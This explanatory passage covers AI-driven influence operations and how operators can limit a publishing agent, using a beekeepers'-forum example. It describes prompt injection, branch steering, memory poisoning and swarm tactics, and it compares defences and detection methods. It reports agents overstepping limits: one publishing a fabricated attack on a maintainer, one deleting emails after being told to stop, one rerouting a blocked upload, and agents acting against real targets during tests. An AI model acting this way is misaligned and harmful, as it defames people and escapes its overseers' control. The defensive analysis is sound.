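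- The human comments came from whoever happened to reply, so many may have been half-hearted. In the experiment with debaters, the AI was 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary people and only about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters.
- A delta records what someone says just after an argument. It doesn't show what they believe a month later.

A researcher also checked every comment before it was posted, so the study did not test an agent working alone. Its best-supported result is that AI-written comments seem to have passed as human for four months among people who argue for fun and presumably read replies closely, though even this relies on the researchers' own account.

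### False consensus

Each person in the chat experiments faced one persuader, but Schroeder and colleagues think the greater danger comes from what looks like many people agreeing. They are concerned about "swarms", groups of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight.

The argument runs roughly as follows. A swarm joins several largely unrelated communities and introduces the same idea in each, in the local style. Its accounts like and support one another's posts. Real people often judge what to believe by what others around them seem to believe, so they conclude that opinion is shifting. Some then repeat the idea themselves, which makes part of the consensus genuine.

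People who fall for this needn't be stupid, because agreement between independent witnesses is good evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member of the beekeepers' forum thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that the breeder sold infected colonies. Five members then report sick bees, and each report is twice as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, so they become 32 to 19, or about 63%. If one person controls all five accounts, the five reports are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance should rise only to about 10%. A reader who arrives at 63% has calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the reports are independent. Chen and colleagues' search agents made the same mistake when three planted sources agreed.

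Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to establish who is behind an account. They think a move to smaller communities and trusted news outlets could lessen the harms.

So far there is little sign of this happening on a large scale. DiResta's October review says that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question. Likewise, none of the six operations described earlier from Anthropic's September report got beyond Category 3, even though the company had chosen its most notable cases.

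The cases a company catches are a biased sample, and it may have stopped some before they had time to grow. This matters less for large campaigns, because a story that reached millions of people would probably attract journalists and investigators whichever model produced it. But a few dozen accounts used for a year to make friends in local forums might never be found, and those are closer to what Schroeder and colleagues fear. The known cases are therefore decent evidence that there haven't been many huge successes, but poor evidence about how many quiet ones there have been.

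Another reply is that some harm doesn't need a mass audience. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass a journalist or dissident with thousands of tailored messages, and that the victim may have left public life before anyone establishes that the crowd was fake. One agent may be enough, as when an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a software maintainer. National opinion polls wouldn't detect either kind of attack. For the breeder, the relevant audience is a few hundred local beekeepers, and losing twenty of them as customers might close the business.

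On balance, the evidence does not prove that swarms can move public opinion, but it is much less reassuring about harm to a named person or a small community. An operator should therefore worry more about what its agent publishes about individuals than about the agent's effect on elections.

### Simulated audiences

Researchers can't ethically release a swarm on real people, so some release one on simulated people. The largest of these projects, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), built an artificial social network of up to 100,000 "civilians", each run by a language model. AI "operators" posted and commented there, guided by an AI manager that measured progress and revised their instructions.

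Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for a belief such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encounters a post, another model rates it, and the software changes the number by

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is the rated persuasiveness of the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for how readily this civilian changes. The factor *r* shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, *λ* is the general rate at which this belief can move, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and *γ* is the rating model's confidence. With illustrative values of *p* = 0.5, *τ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.8, and the rest set to 1, the belief moves by 0.024. If *λ* were 0.2, it would move by 0.048.

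The researchers choose *λ* before the run, so the size of the final effect depends partly on the value they pick. Simulating more civilians cannot show whether that value matches real people.

The main results came from 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 civilians each, with and without 1,000 operators. The operators raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. The differences were statistically clear, which means that the simulator produced them reliably. They are not evidence that real people's views would change by the same amount, and Olejnik and colleagues say that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The run with 100,000 civilians showed that the software works at that size, but added nothing to the estimate of the effect.

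Olejnik makes a stronger claim on his blog, that the AI manager and operators "carried the operation end to end". Both statements can be true. The simulation is fair evidence that agents can plan, post, measure and adjust without a person choosing each action. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which 10 of 50 agents were operators promoting a fictitious candidate. The results were consistent when the researchers expanded the network to 500 agents. Neither project had a real audience that could ignore the agents, mock them or report them to a moderator.

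*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 users and repeatedly prompts a language model to predict what each user would believe after reading the posts shown to them, instead of using a fixed formula. This replaces the researchers' *λ* with the model's predictions of how people change their minds, which may be no more accurate.

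Their study is still useful for distinguishing how many users a story reaches from how much it changes their beliefs. Accounts that amplified an existing story reached the most users, whereas accounts that replied with an opposing story changed beliefs the most. Introducing a new story took far more accounts, and reached over 80% of users only when the attacker controlled 30% of the network. But the study tested each method on a different political topic, so the topics may explain some of the differences.

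Simulations are best suited to comparing options under the same assumptions. The beekeepers' association could compare a limit of five posts a day with a rule that a person must approve any post naming a business. It should then repeat the comparison with *λ* halved and doubled. If the approval rule does better every time, the association has some reason to prefer it, though the simulations can't predict how many members would believe the story about the breeder.

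## Restricting what a deployed agent can publish

The beekeepers' association can limit what the agent is able to publish when a rival breeder's false web page misleads it. These limits are needed because the association can't stop the breeder from posting such a page or count on the model to reject it. The first design decisions matter most because they remove risks that later ones only reduce.

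### Whether the agent needs to publish

Answering beginners' questions is the only one of the agent's tasks that requires a language model to write for the public. Ordinary software can post notices from the association's calendar, and nothing written on the forum will change them. On social media, the agent could draft replies for the secretary to post, which would take the secretary a few minutes a day and make replies somewhat slower.

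Developers can also limit an agent to prewritten answers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build a restricted agent. In the simplest, the "action selector", the model only picks from a fixed list. The beekeepers' agent might choose among fifty answers written by the committee. The breeder couldn't add anything to them, because the model would never read a web page. However, the agent couldn't answer questions the committee hadn't foreseen, and it might sometimes pick the wrong answer.

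For agents that need more freedom, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data and send messages to untrusted people should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward its owner's private mail. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private mail, or can send mail only to trusted people.

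The forum agent reads strangers' text and posts in public, so it could publish a false accusation against a breeder even if it has no secrets to leak. It still seems to pass the rule, provided the association keeps its membership records elsewhere. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a "lower consequence" outcome that the rule doesn't cover. The association would do better to count its own trusted account as a sensitive system. The agent then has all three properties and needs supervision.

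### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

If the agent must write its own answers, the next step is to keep web pages away from the part that chooses its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all six designs on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

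In "plan-then-execute", the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. In "map-reduce", a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only something harmless, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. The "dual LLM" design uses a privileged model, which plans and has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. In "code-then-execute", the privileged model writes its plan as a computer program. "Context minimisation" removes a person's request from the model's input once the software has acted on it, so that the request can't also shape the final reply.

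CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual design with a written program. On the beekeepers' forum, only the secretary's instructions would count as trusted. A member's question would be data, since anyone can register. The privileged model might write this:

```
question = read_post(thread)
query    = reader("write a search query", question)
pages    = search_web(query)
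answer   = reader("answer from these pages", question, pages)
post_reply(thread, answer)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the lines in order, tracks where each value came from and checks any security rules before each tool call. If a page contains an instruction for AI assistants to message every member, `reader` may follow it, but `reader` can only return text, and no line of the program sends messages to members.

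*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared defences for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The figures for CaMeL, one of the defences, came from its published results.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking untrusted text as untrusted | 71.7% | 41.7% |
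| Detecting injections with a separate model | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Rewriting tool results to remove instructions | 74.1% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there were no attacks, the agent completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL than with no defence. When attacks were present, it completed 54.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 50.0% with no defence.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of cooperating agents running five different models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The remaining attacks got through when one agent passed work to another. The first agent put text from a web page into its request, and the second treated the whole request as trusted. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero in 949 attacked cases per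 model.

On a second set of tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because an agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when the data required one. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters. Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose even more performance, because their planner has to account in advance for every window that might appear. In Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues' *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

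Whether CaMeL is worth using depends partly on the model. Without it, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of Peters-Gill and colleagues' cases against GPT-4.1, but in only 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Leading models therefore gain little measured security from CaMeL. It may still be worth using with them because a fixed plan should also withstand untested injections, and the zero for GPT-5.5 may only mean that the benchmark's attacks were weak.

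*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results. A simplified version of CaMeL gave no measurable gain in security, and Progent, another system of restrictions, cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These conclusions apply only to the paper's own adaptations, which guarded a command line. A fixed plan should suit the forum agent better, because that agent needs only a few actions, whereas a command line accepts almost any.

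### Why the words still need checking

In the beekeepers' program, the actions depend only on the secretary's instructions, so the pages can't add one. But the reply has to draw on the pages, and `answer` contains whatever the reader writes. If a buying guide describes an inspection that never happened, the accusation goes out in an ordinary reply, which the program was always permitted to post.

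Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to its owner's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the entire text of the email, though not who receives it. A page can also influence which of several planned actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and used a fake cookie notice to get an agent to click an advertisement. If the forum program included the instruction "if the pages report an outbreak, alert all members", a false report could trigger the alert, so the secretary should leave out branches like that.

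Defences against injected instructions don't protect against false pages that contain no such instructions, so the agent also has to check its sources. In Bi and colleagues' shopping tests, agents rarely did this on their own. Schlichtkrull's experiment suggests that giving them critical notes about sources can help. On average, models passed on 39% of misleading documents when given a sentence refuting each one and 15% when given a critical note about its source, compared with 89% without either. The source note worked better than the refutation for every model. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

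Notes about sources are also more practical, since one note covers everything a site publishes, while a refutation covers a single claim and may not exist yet.

Since the agent may not be able to write good notes, the association could list trusted sources in advance. For claims about disease or treatment, the agent might use only the government bee inspectorate and two universities. That would exclude the breeder's guide and any blogs that agreed with it. The agent would miss some real news at first, and it could still misreport what a listed site says.

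### Checking permission outside the model

A limit written only in an agent's standing instructions is more text for the model to process, and the model might not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her real emails anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

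A gateway program between the agent and the forum can enforce limits that the model can't override, as one did in Boots's tests. When the agent tries to act, the gateway checks the action, the thread and the day's total against a list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so a successful login is not enough.

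The gateway should hold the forum password so that the agent can post only through the gateway, because blocked agents do try other routes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach.

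The secretary can write the list by hand for a handful of actions, but an agent with hundreds of tools needs some way to sort them. Yan used a language model. When a simulated rule banned one type of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person lowered the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. Yan concludes that this sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Even a perfect gateway would let the false accusation through in a permitted reply.

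### Asking a person to approve posts

A person can ask where a claim came from and so catch what the gateway can't. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from software development, and it is discouraging.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

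Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend in real projects. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved, which could explain why reviewers approved more of it and commented less, but the researchers did not measure its quality.

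Some users stop requiring approval altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent proceed without asking.

The closest evidence on publishing comes from a study by Yan, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Nobody had requested seven of them, including a public post saying that the user was travelling. Among people who had to approve every action, 20.6% allowed the post. When a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to people, 29.5% allowed it. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and 48.4% of those who then saw the post allowed it.

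People in the third group handled about 11 requests each, against 18 in the first group and 10 in the second, so the number of requests is unlikely to explain the result. The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is loose, because only people who had chosen "ask" saw the request, and Yan assigned the last recruits to this group alone. Still, "ask" clearly gives much weaker protection than "never".

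People challenge some decisions more than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though this may reflect preference more than vigilance. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent write code unattended but checks every review it drafts of other people's work. The secretary could likewise carefully read a few social media drafts a week instead of approving forty forum replies a day.

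Each request should show the full text, everyone it names and the sources behind it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the action can be reversed. The secretary should treat a public post as irreversible, since deleting the post doesn't remove its content from a newsletter that has already repeated it.

### Limiting audience, rate and names

**Audience.** The gateway can restrict the agent to the thread where someone asked a question and block private messages and announcements. A similar limit would have stopped the agent Ash from emailing a false warning to its full mailing list. Restricting an agent to familiar people is less protective than it sounds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant that can write only to colleagues can still tell one of them to ignore a security alert. Members-only posts also go to the people most likely to trust them.

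An operator can also limit how often an agent posts. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes limits on outgoing requests among its design patterns for agents. At one post a minute, a hijacked agent would publish 480 posts in an eight-hour night. A limit of 20 a day would hold it to at most 40, since the night could include parts of two calendar days. But some members would have to wait for an answer in the busy spring season. The limit would also do little to protect the breeder's competitor, who could lose customers over a single post.

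**Names.** For that reason, the association needs a separate limit on naming people and businesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recognises 90% of the accusations that name someone. If it holds those for the secretary, who rejects half, 55% of the accusations still appear (the 10% it missed plus half of the 90% it caught). If the secretary is no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, about 88% appear. If the software instead blocks every accusation it recognises, only the 10% it missed appear.

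Refusing is therefore much safer than asking. The agent could no longer recommend a supplier by name, but it could link to the association's list. The secretary would have to write any genuine warning about a breeder. A determined attacker could still get a description such as "the breeder by the old mill" past the software.

### Limiting what the agent remembers

Memory undermines any safeguard that applies to a single session. The Rule of Two, for example, lets an agent with all three properties continue safely by starting a new session. If the agent saves a note from an untrusted page, the next session starts with that page's claims. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that earlier conversations may contain untrusted material and shouldn't be reused in later tasks.

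The association can limit which notes the agent writes and how long it keeps them. In the earlier example of memory poisoning, the false story had about an 85% chance of appearing in at least one of the next 200 replies. If the software deletes notes early enough that each can affect only 50 replies, the overall risk falls to about 46%. If the agent keeps notes for the full time but stores only a tenth of the false stories it would have stored before, the risk falls to about 8%. Storing fewer false stories helps more here because a single note can affect so many replies.

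The software could save lasting notes only from the secretary and delete everything else when a thread closes. Members would then have to repeat themselves, which is a fairly small inconvenience on a forum where old threads stay readable. If the association keeps other notes, each needs its source and original date. Otherwise an old claim can get a new date when it is summarized, and the deletion rule will miss it.

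Clearing the conversation after an attack is no substitute for these limits, since it didn't clearly help Boots's agents to recover.

### Labelling posts as automated

A label such as "automated reply" shows members that no committee member wrote the post. It removes one kind of deception, about who is speaking, and takes almost no effort to add. Some members may take the answers less seriously, which is partly the purpose of the label. The publishing software should add it, because an injected instruction could cause the model to omit it.

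Labeling a post doesn't correct a false accusation in it, and the label can disappear when another agent quotes the post. Linking each claim to its source would help readers more, because they could see that the "inspection" came from a rival breeder's website.

### Adding training and filters

Developers also train models to resist injected instructions, and operators can add filters that look for such instructions in what an agent reads. Both are worth having, but among the extra defences in *INFUSE*, only one, built into the model itself, produced a measurable improvement.

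Filters are easy to overrate. The rewriting filter in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison stopped every attack on AgentDojo but let 16.3% through on another benchmark. They concluded that the usual attacks are too weak to test a defence properly. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) revised the injections after each failure, and one filter that had blocked every fixed attack then let 28% through. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions held up better, but they often made the agent considerably less useful.

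Ma and colleagues also found that agents were most vulnerable when the user's request let the content they read determine what they did. Asking an agent to answer the question in a thread is therefore safer than asking it to deal with whatever members ask for.

None of this removes a false claim written in plain, factual language. Training a model against propaganda, as Jose and colleagues did, wouldn't remove one either, because it teaches the model to avoid a style of writing.

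### The forum agent before and after

The table shows how these choices apply to the agent's entry points. In the new set-up, the agent answers questions on the forum in its own words but can't name people or businesses. It has no access to the social media account, and ordinary software posts the meeting notices.

| Entry point | Before | After | Worst post still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The secretary can change anything alone | Two committee members approve changes, and the gateway keeps its own limits | Slanted advice in up to 20 replies a day |
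| Chat channel for giving orders | An order can trigger a notice to all members | Orders can produce only drafts | A false notice that the secretary approves by mistake |
| Added skills | A stranger can update a skill that has access to every tool | The agent uses only fixed copies that the secretary has read | Slanted advice that the secretary failed to notice in a skill |
| The model | Updates take effect immediately | The secretary repeats the tests before changing version | A slant that the tests missed |
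| Forum posts | The agent can reply anywhere and repeat any claim | The agent replies only in the same thread and names nobody | A dangerous dose of mite treatment |
| Replies on social media | The agent answers in public | The agent writes drafts | An insult or endorsement that the secretary approves by mistake |
| Search results and web pages | The agent can use any page | Claims about disease and treatment come only from listed sites | An accusation that identifies the breeder without a name |
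| Likes and view counts | The agent receives them | The agent doesn't receive them | None by this route |
| Memory notes | Anyone's words can become a lasting note | Only the secretary's notes outlast a thread | A false claim repeated later in the same thread |

The accusation against the breeder is now much harder to publish, but bad advice about a treatment isn't, because it names nobody and stays within every limit. The association could deal with the most dangerous case by having the gateway reject any reply that states a dose and having the agent link to the manufacturer's instructions instead.

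## Detecting manipulation and finding who caused it

An accusation against the breeder may still reach the forum, posted by the association's own agent or by a dozen strangers' accounts. Someone then has to recognise it as manipulation and work out who caused it, and doing one doesn't guarantee doing the other. A moderator can remove fifty fake accounts without learning who ran them, and the association can know that its agent posted a falsehood without knowing why.

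### What each party can see

The developer of a hosted model can see content being produced. If a customer asks for fifty comments by invented beekeepers, the developer has the request, the comments and the customer's payment details. It usually can't see where the comments go or how many people read them.

A social media platform can see when each account was opened, which network address it uses, when it posts and who responds. But the platform can't see any prompt used to write a comment, so praise for a pesticide looks the same whether a beekeeper or a model wrote it.

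An agent's operator can use the agent's logs to connect a page it read on Monday with a post it published on Tuesday, but can't use them to show who wrote the page or whether the same person has misled other associations' agents.

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how it is used. In IntelEye's case, outsiders had to rely on the accounts' behaviour and what the company chose to admit. Developers of hosted models also have a limited view when an operator splits one agent's work across several models, because each developer sees only part of the activity.

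Investigators therefore share indicators, such as account names, web domains and passages of text. A developer can search its records for a domain that a platform finds suspicious, and a platform can check which other accounts share an address with one that a developer has banned. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan tweets in this way. Sharing full transcripts is harder because they contain private material. When Anthropic and a British government institute investigated an incident together this year, they let a few researchers on each side read the originals and gave a larger group redacted copies.

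### Single posts and groups of accounts

A moderator who judges one post at a time can assess only its wording. That may be enough to catch a crude threat or a known scam, but it doesn't help with a post from an invented persona, such as a retired beekeeper, because the only false thing about the post is its author. Software that recognises AI-written text doesn't solve this either, since many honest people use chatbots to tidy up their prose.

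Coordinated accounts leave evidence that is visible only when their activity is compared. They may post within seconds of one another, share a network address or payment card, or introduce the same unusual claim in several places at once. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a combination is much more convincing than any one alone.

The clearest published example involving agents comes from Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. About 76% of the gaps were under a minute. If two unrelated accounts each comment at a random moment in the same three hours, their comments will fall within a minute of each other only about 1% of the time. Nearly all the activity with a usable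 timestamp occurred on February 5.

A comparison of the wording would have missed this group. Comments from the same account in the group had an average similarity of 0.157, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li takes the timing as proof of a single operator but concedes that the varied wording could mean several operators. The timing is good evidence of a shared script, whether one operator ran it or several did. This was also an easy case, because the group posted tens of thousands of comments in a day, which few operations do. A few dozen accounts that each comment twice a day would produce far fewer coincidences in timing.

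Olejnik suggests looking for personas that are too consistent. The small models' replies kept to their assigned politics and tone across many subjects, whereas a real person might be angry about pesticides and mild about everything else. But some real people are angry about most subjects. The suggestion is also based on generated replies rather than on catching covert accounts on a live platform.

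Coordinated activity also doesn't prove that a person directed the agents. Agents with the same default timer start running at the same moments. In the British incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. An outside observer would have seen shared accounts and a common purpose, and might reasonably have inferred that someone was directing the group.

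### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and agents run 0.5% of them. The detector catches 90% of the agents' accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

- Agents run 5,000 accounts, and the detector flags 4,500 of them.
- People run 995,000 accounts, and the detector flags 19,900 of them.
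- It flags 24,400 accounts in total, of which 4,500, or 18%, are right.

If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would shut out more than four people for each agent, because agents run so few of its accounts. On a forum where agents ran 20% of the accounts, about 92% of those the same detector flagged would belong to agents.

When agents are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few agents. Catching all 5,000 would raise the share of correct flags only to 20%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 82%. Adding a second check can have a similar effect. Suppose it looks for accounts that repeatedly post within seconds of the same partners, and that it flags 60% of the agents' accounts but only 1% of people's. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, both checks flag 2,700 agents' accounts and 199 people's accounts,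 so 93% of the accounts flagged by both belong to agents. However, requiring both flags misses 2,300 agents' accounts, and the second check can't detect an agent working alone.

A correct flag may still not be a reason to act. A detector that perfectly identified agents would flag the beekeepers' agent even while it was answering questions about mites.

Developers searching their own records also have to find a few cases among a very large number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for further cases after Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found only the four incidents the company already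 knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them. It left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, so a better detector would not have found the fourth.

### Asking people to prove they are people

A platform could avoid the detection problem by requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a distinct person. The better designs don't reveal who that person is. The credential mainly limits how many accounts one operator can run. IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, and under a strict scheme it would have needed the credentials of 10,000 people.

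Requiring credentials mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. On the same platform of a million accounts, suppose 3% of the human users can't or won't get a credential, because they lack papers or a suitable phone, or don't trust the issuer. The platform then loses 29,850 people to exclude 5,000 agents. Those who stay away are likely to include people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. Checking that nobody enrols twice can also require sensitive data. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises. Kenya suspended its enrolment over privacy concerns in 2023, and Spain did the same in 2024.

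A credential shows that a person opened the account, not that a person writes the posts. The holder can lend or sell the credential, or connect an agent to the verified account. The scheme also wouldn't stop the beekeepers' agent, because it posts for a real association with a real secretary, and it would be expensive for a small forum.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Finding the cause can be difficult even when everyone knows which agent published something. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up some of the code in Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers to learn on.

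Within hours, the agent published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal details, and it presented some invented details as fact. It then linked to the post in the Matplotlib discussion. It later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

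The post meets the definition of manipulative content because it used false claims and the threat of public shame to pressure someone who had made a routine decision. It was much less clear who wanted it. The evidence in Shambaugh's series of blog posts about the case comes from three sources.

The agent's public activity log on GitHub showed it working day and night for about 59 hours, and the attack appeared roughly eight hours in. No person could type for that long, so software must have done most of the work. But a person needs only ten seconds to tell an agent to write an attack, and a public log of the agent's actions wouldn't record that instruction.

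**The operator's account.** About a week later, someone claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as an experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Scheduled jobs had the agent look for bugs, submit fixes and write about them. The operator mostly sent brief messages, often telling the agent to reply to comments without asking. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that after the complaints they had told the agent to act more professionally. They had used models from several companies, so no single developer had the whole record.

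The operator published SOUL.md, the agent's personality file of standing instructions. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down". It didn't mention Shambaugh or suggest attacking anyone. The operator couldn't say where some of the lines had come from, and thought that connecting the agent to Moltbook might have led to changes in its files.

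| Possible cause | What supports it | What weakens it, or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the post and pretended to be an agent | Anyone with the login could have published it | The long unbroken stretch of work around it |
| The operator ordered the attack | The operator could have done so in one message, and had reason to deny it | No such message is public, but the denial is only the operator's word |
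| The agent produced it unasked, under the influence of its personality file | The file's combative tone, the timing and the operator's account all fit | A comparison of the agent's behaviour with and without the combative lines |
| An outsider steered the agent | It read public threads and had used Moltbook, and some lines in its file are of unknown origin | Nobody has identified any planted text |

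The third explanation is the best supported, and Shambaugh also considered it the most likely. But it isn't established, because the strongest evidence against the second explanation comes from the person that explanation would incriminate. An unaltered copy of the operator's messages would probably have shown which explanation was correct.

Even on the third explanation, the operator contributed to what happened by giving the agent a blog, leaving a file that told it not to back down, and telling it to deal with criticism by itself. That doesn't settle whether the operator is legally liable.

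### Reading posting times

Shambaugh's 59 hours are a simple form of timing evidence. Li tried to apply the same idea to all of Moltbook, where people could prompt their agents to post or let them post on a timer. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and those intervals should become uneven when a person intervenes.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Suppose one account posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the coefficient is 0.16. A second account posts after gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5 and 8 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but its coefficient is 1.15. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

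The data covered 226,938 posts by accounts active in Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the accounts with enough posts to classify, Li labelled 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six themes that made headlines, such as agents' claims to be conscious, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous account.

This is decent evidence that people were behind a good deal of what looked like spontaneous behaviour, but the percentages are much shakier than they look:

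- Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts needed for classification. The 15.3% is therefore 1,510 accounts, or under 3% of the total.
- An agent that nobody touches can have uneven gaps. Suppose it wakes every four hours and publishes a post with probability *q* each time. The coefficient for its gaps is then √(1 − *q*). It falls below 0.5 only if *q* is above 75%, so an agent that finds something to post about on half its visits scores 0.71 and counts as unclear.
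- A person can have even gaps. An operator who schedules propaganda for every four hours would count as autonomous.
- Nobody had a list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-driven against which to check the results.

Instead of such a list, Li relied on a shutdown of the site that forced every owner to reconnect their agent. The shutdown adds little support because Li's account of it is inconsistent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first, but elsewhere Li says that timer-driven agents resumed before people did. Li also puts the shutdown at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart, and its data include comments from a day in between.

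Regular timing only suggests that nobody intervened shortly before a post. It doesn't show who wanted the content. If the secretary has left standing instructions for the beekeepers' agent to disparage the breeder every morning at nine, the timing will be perfectly regular even though the secretary wanted the posts.

### A test in which nobody asked for deception

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had much better records of an agent that deceived people. AISI had given agents the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions,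 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

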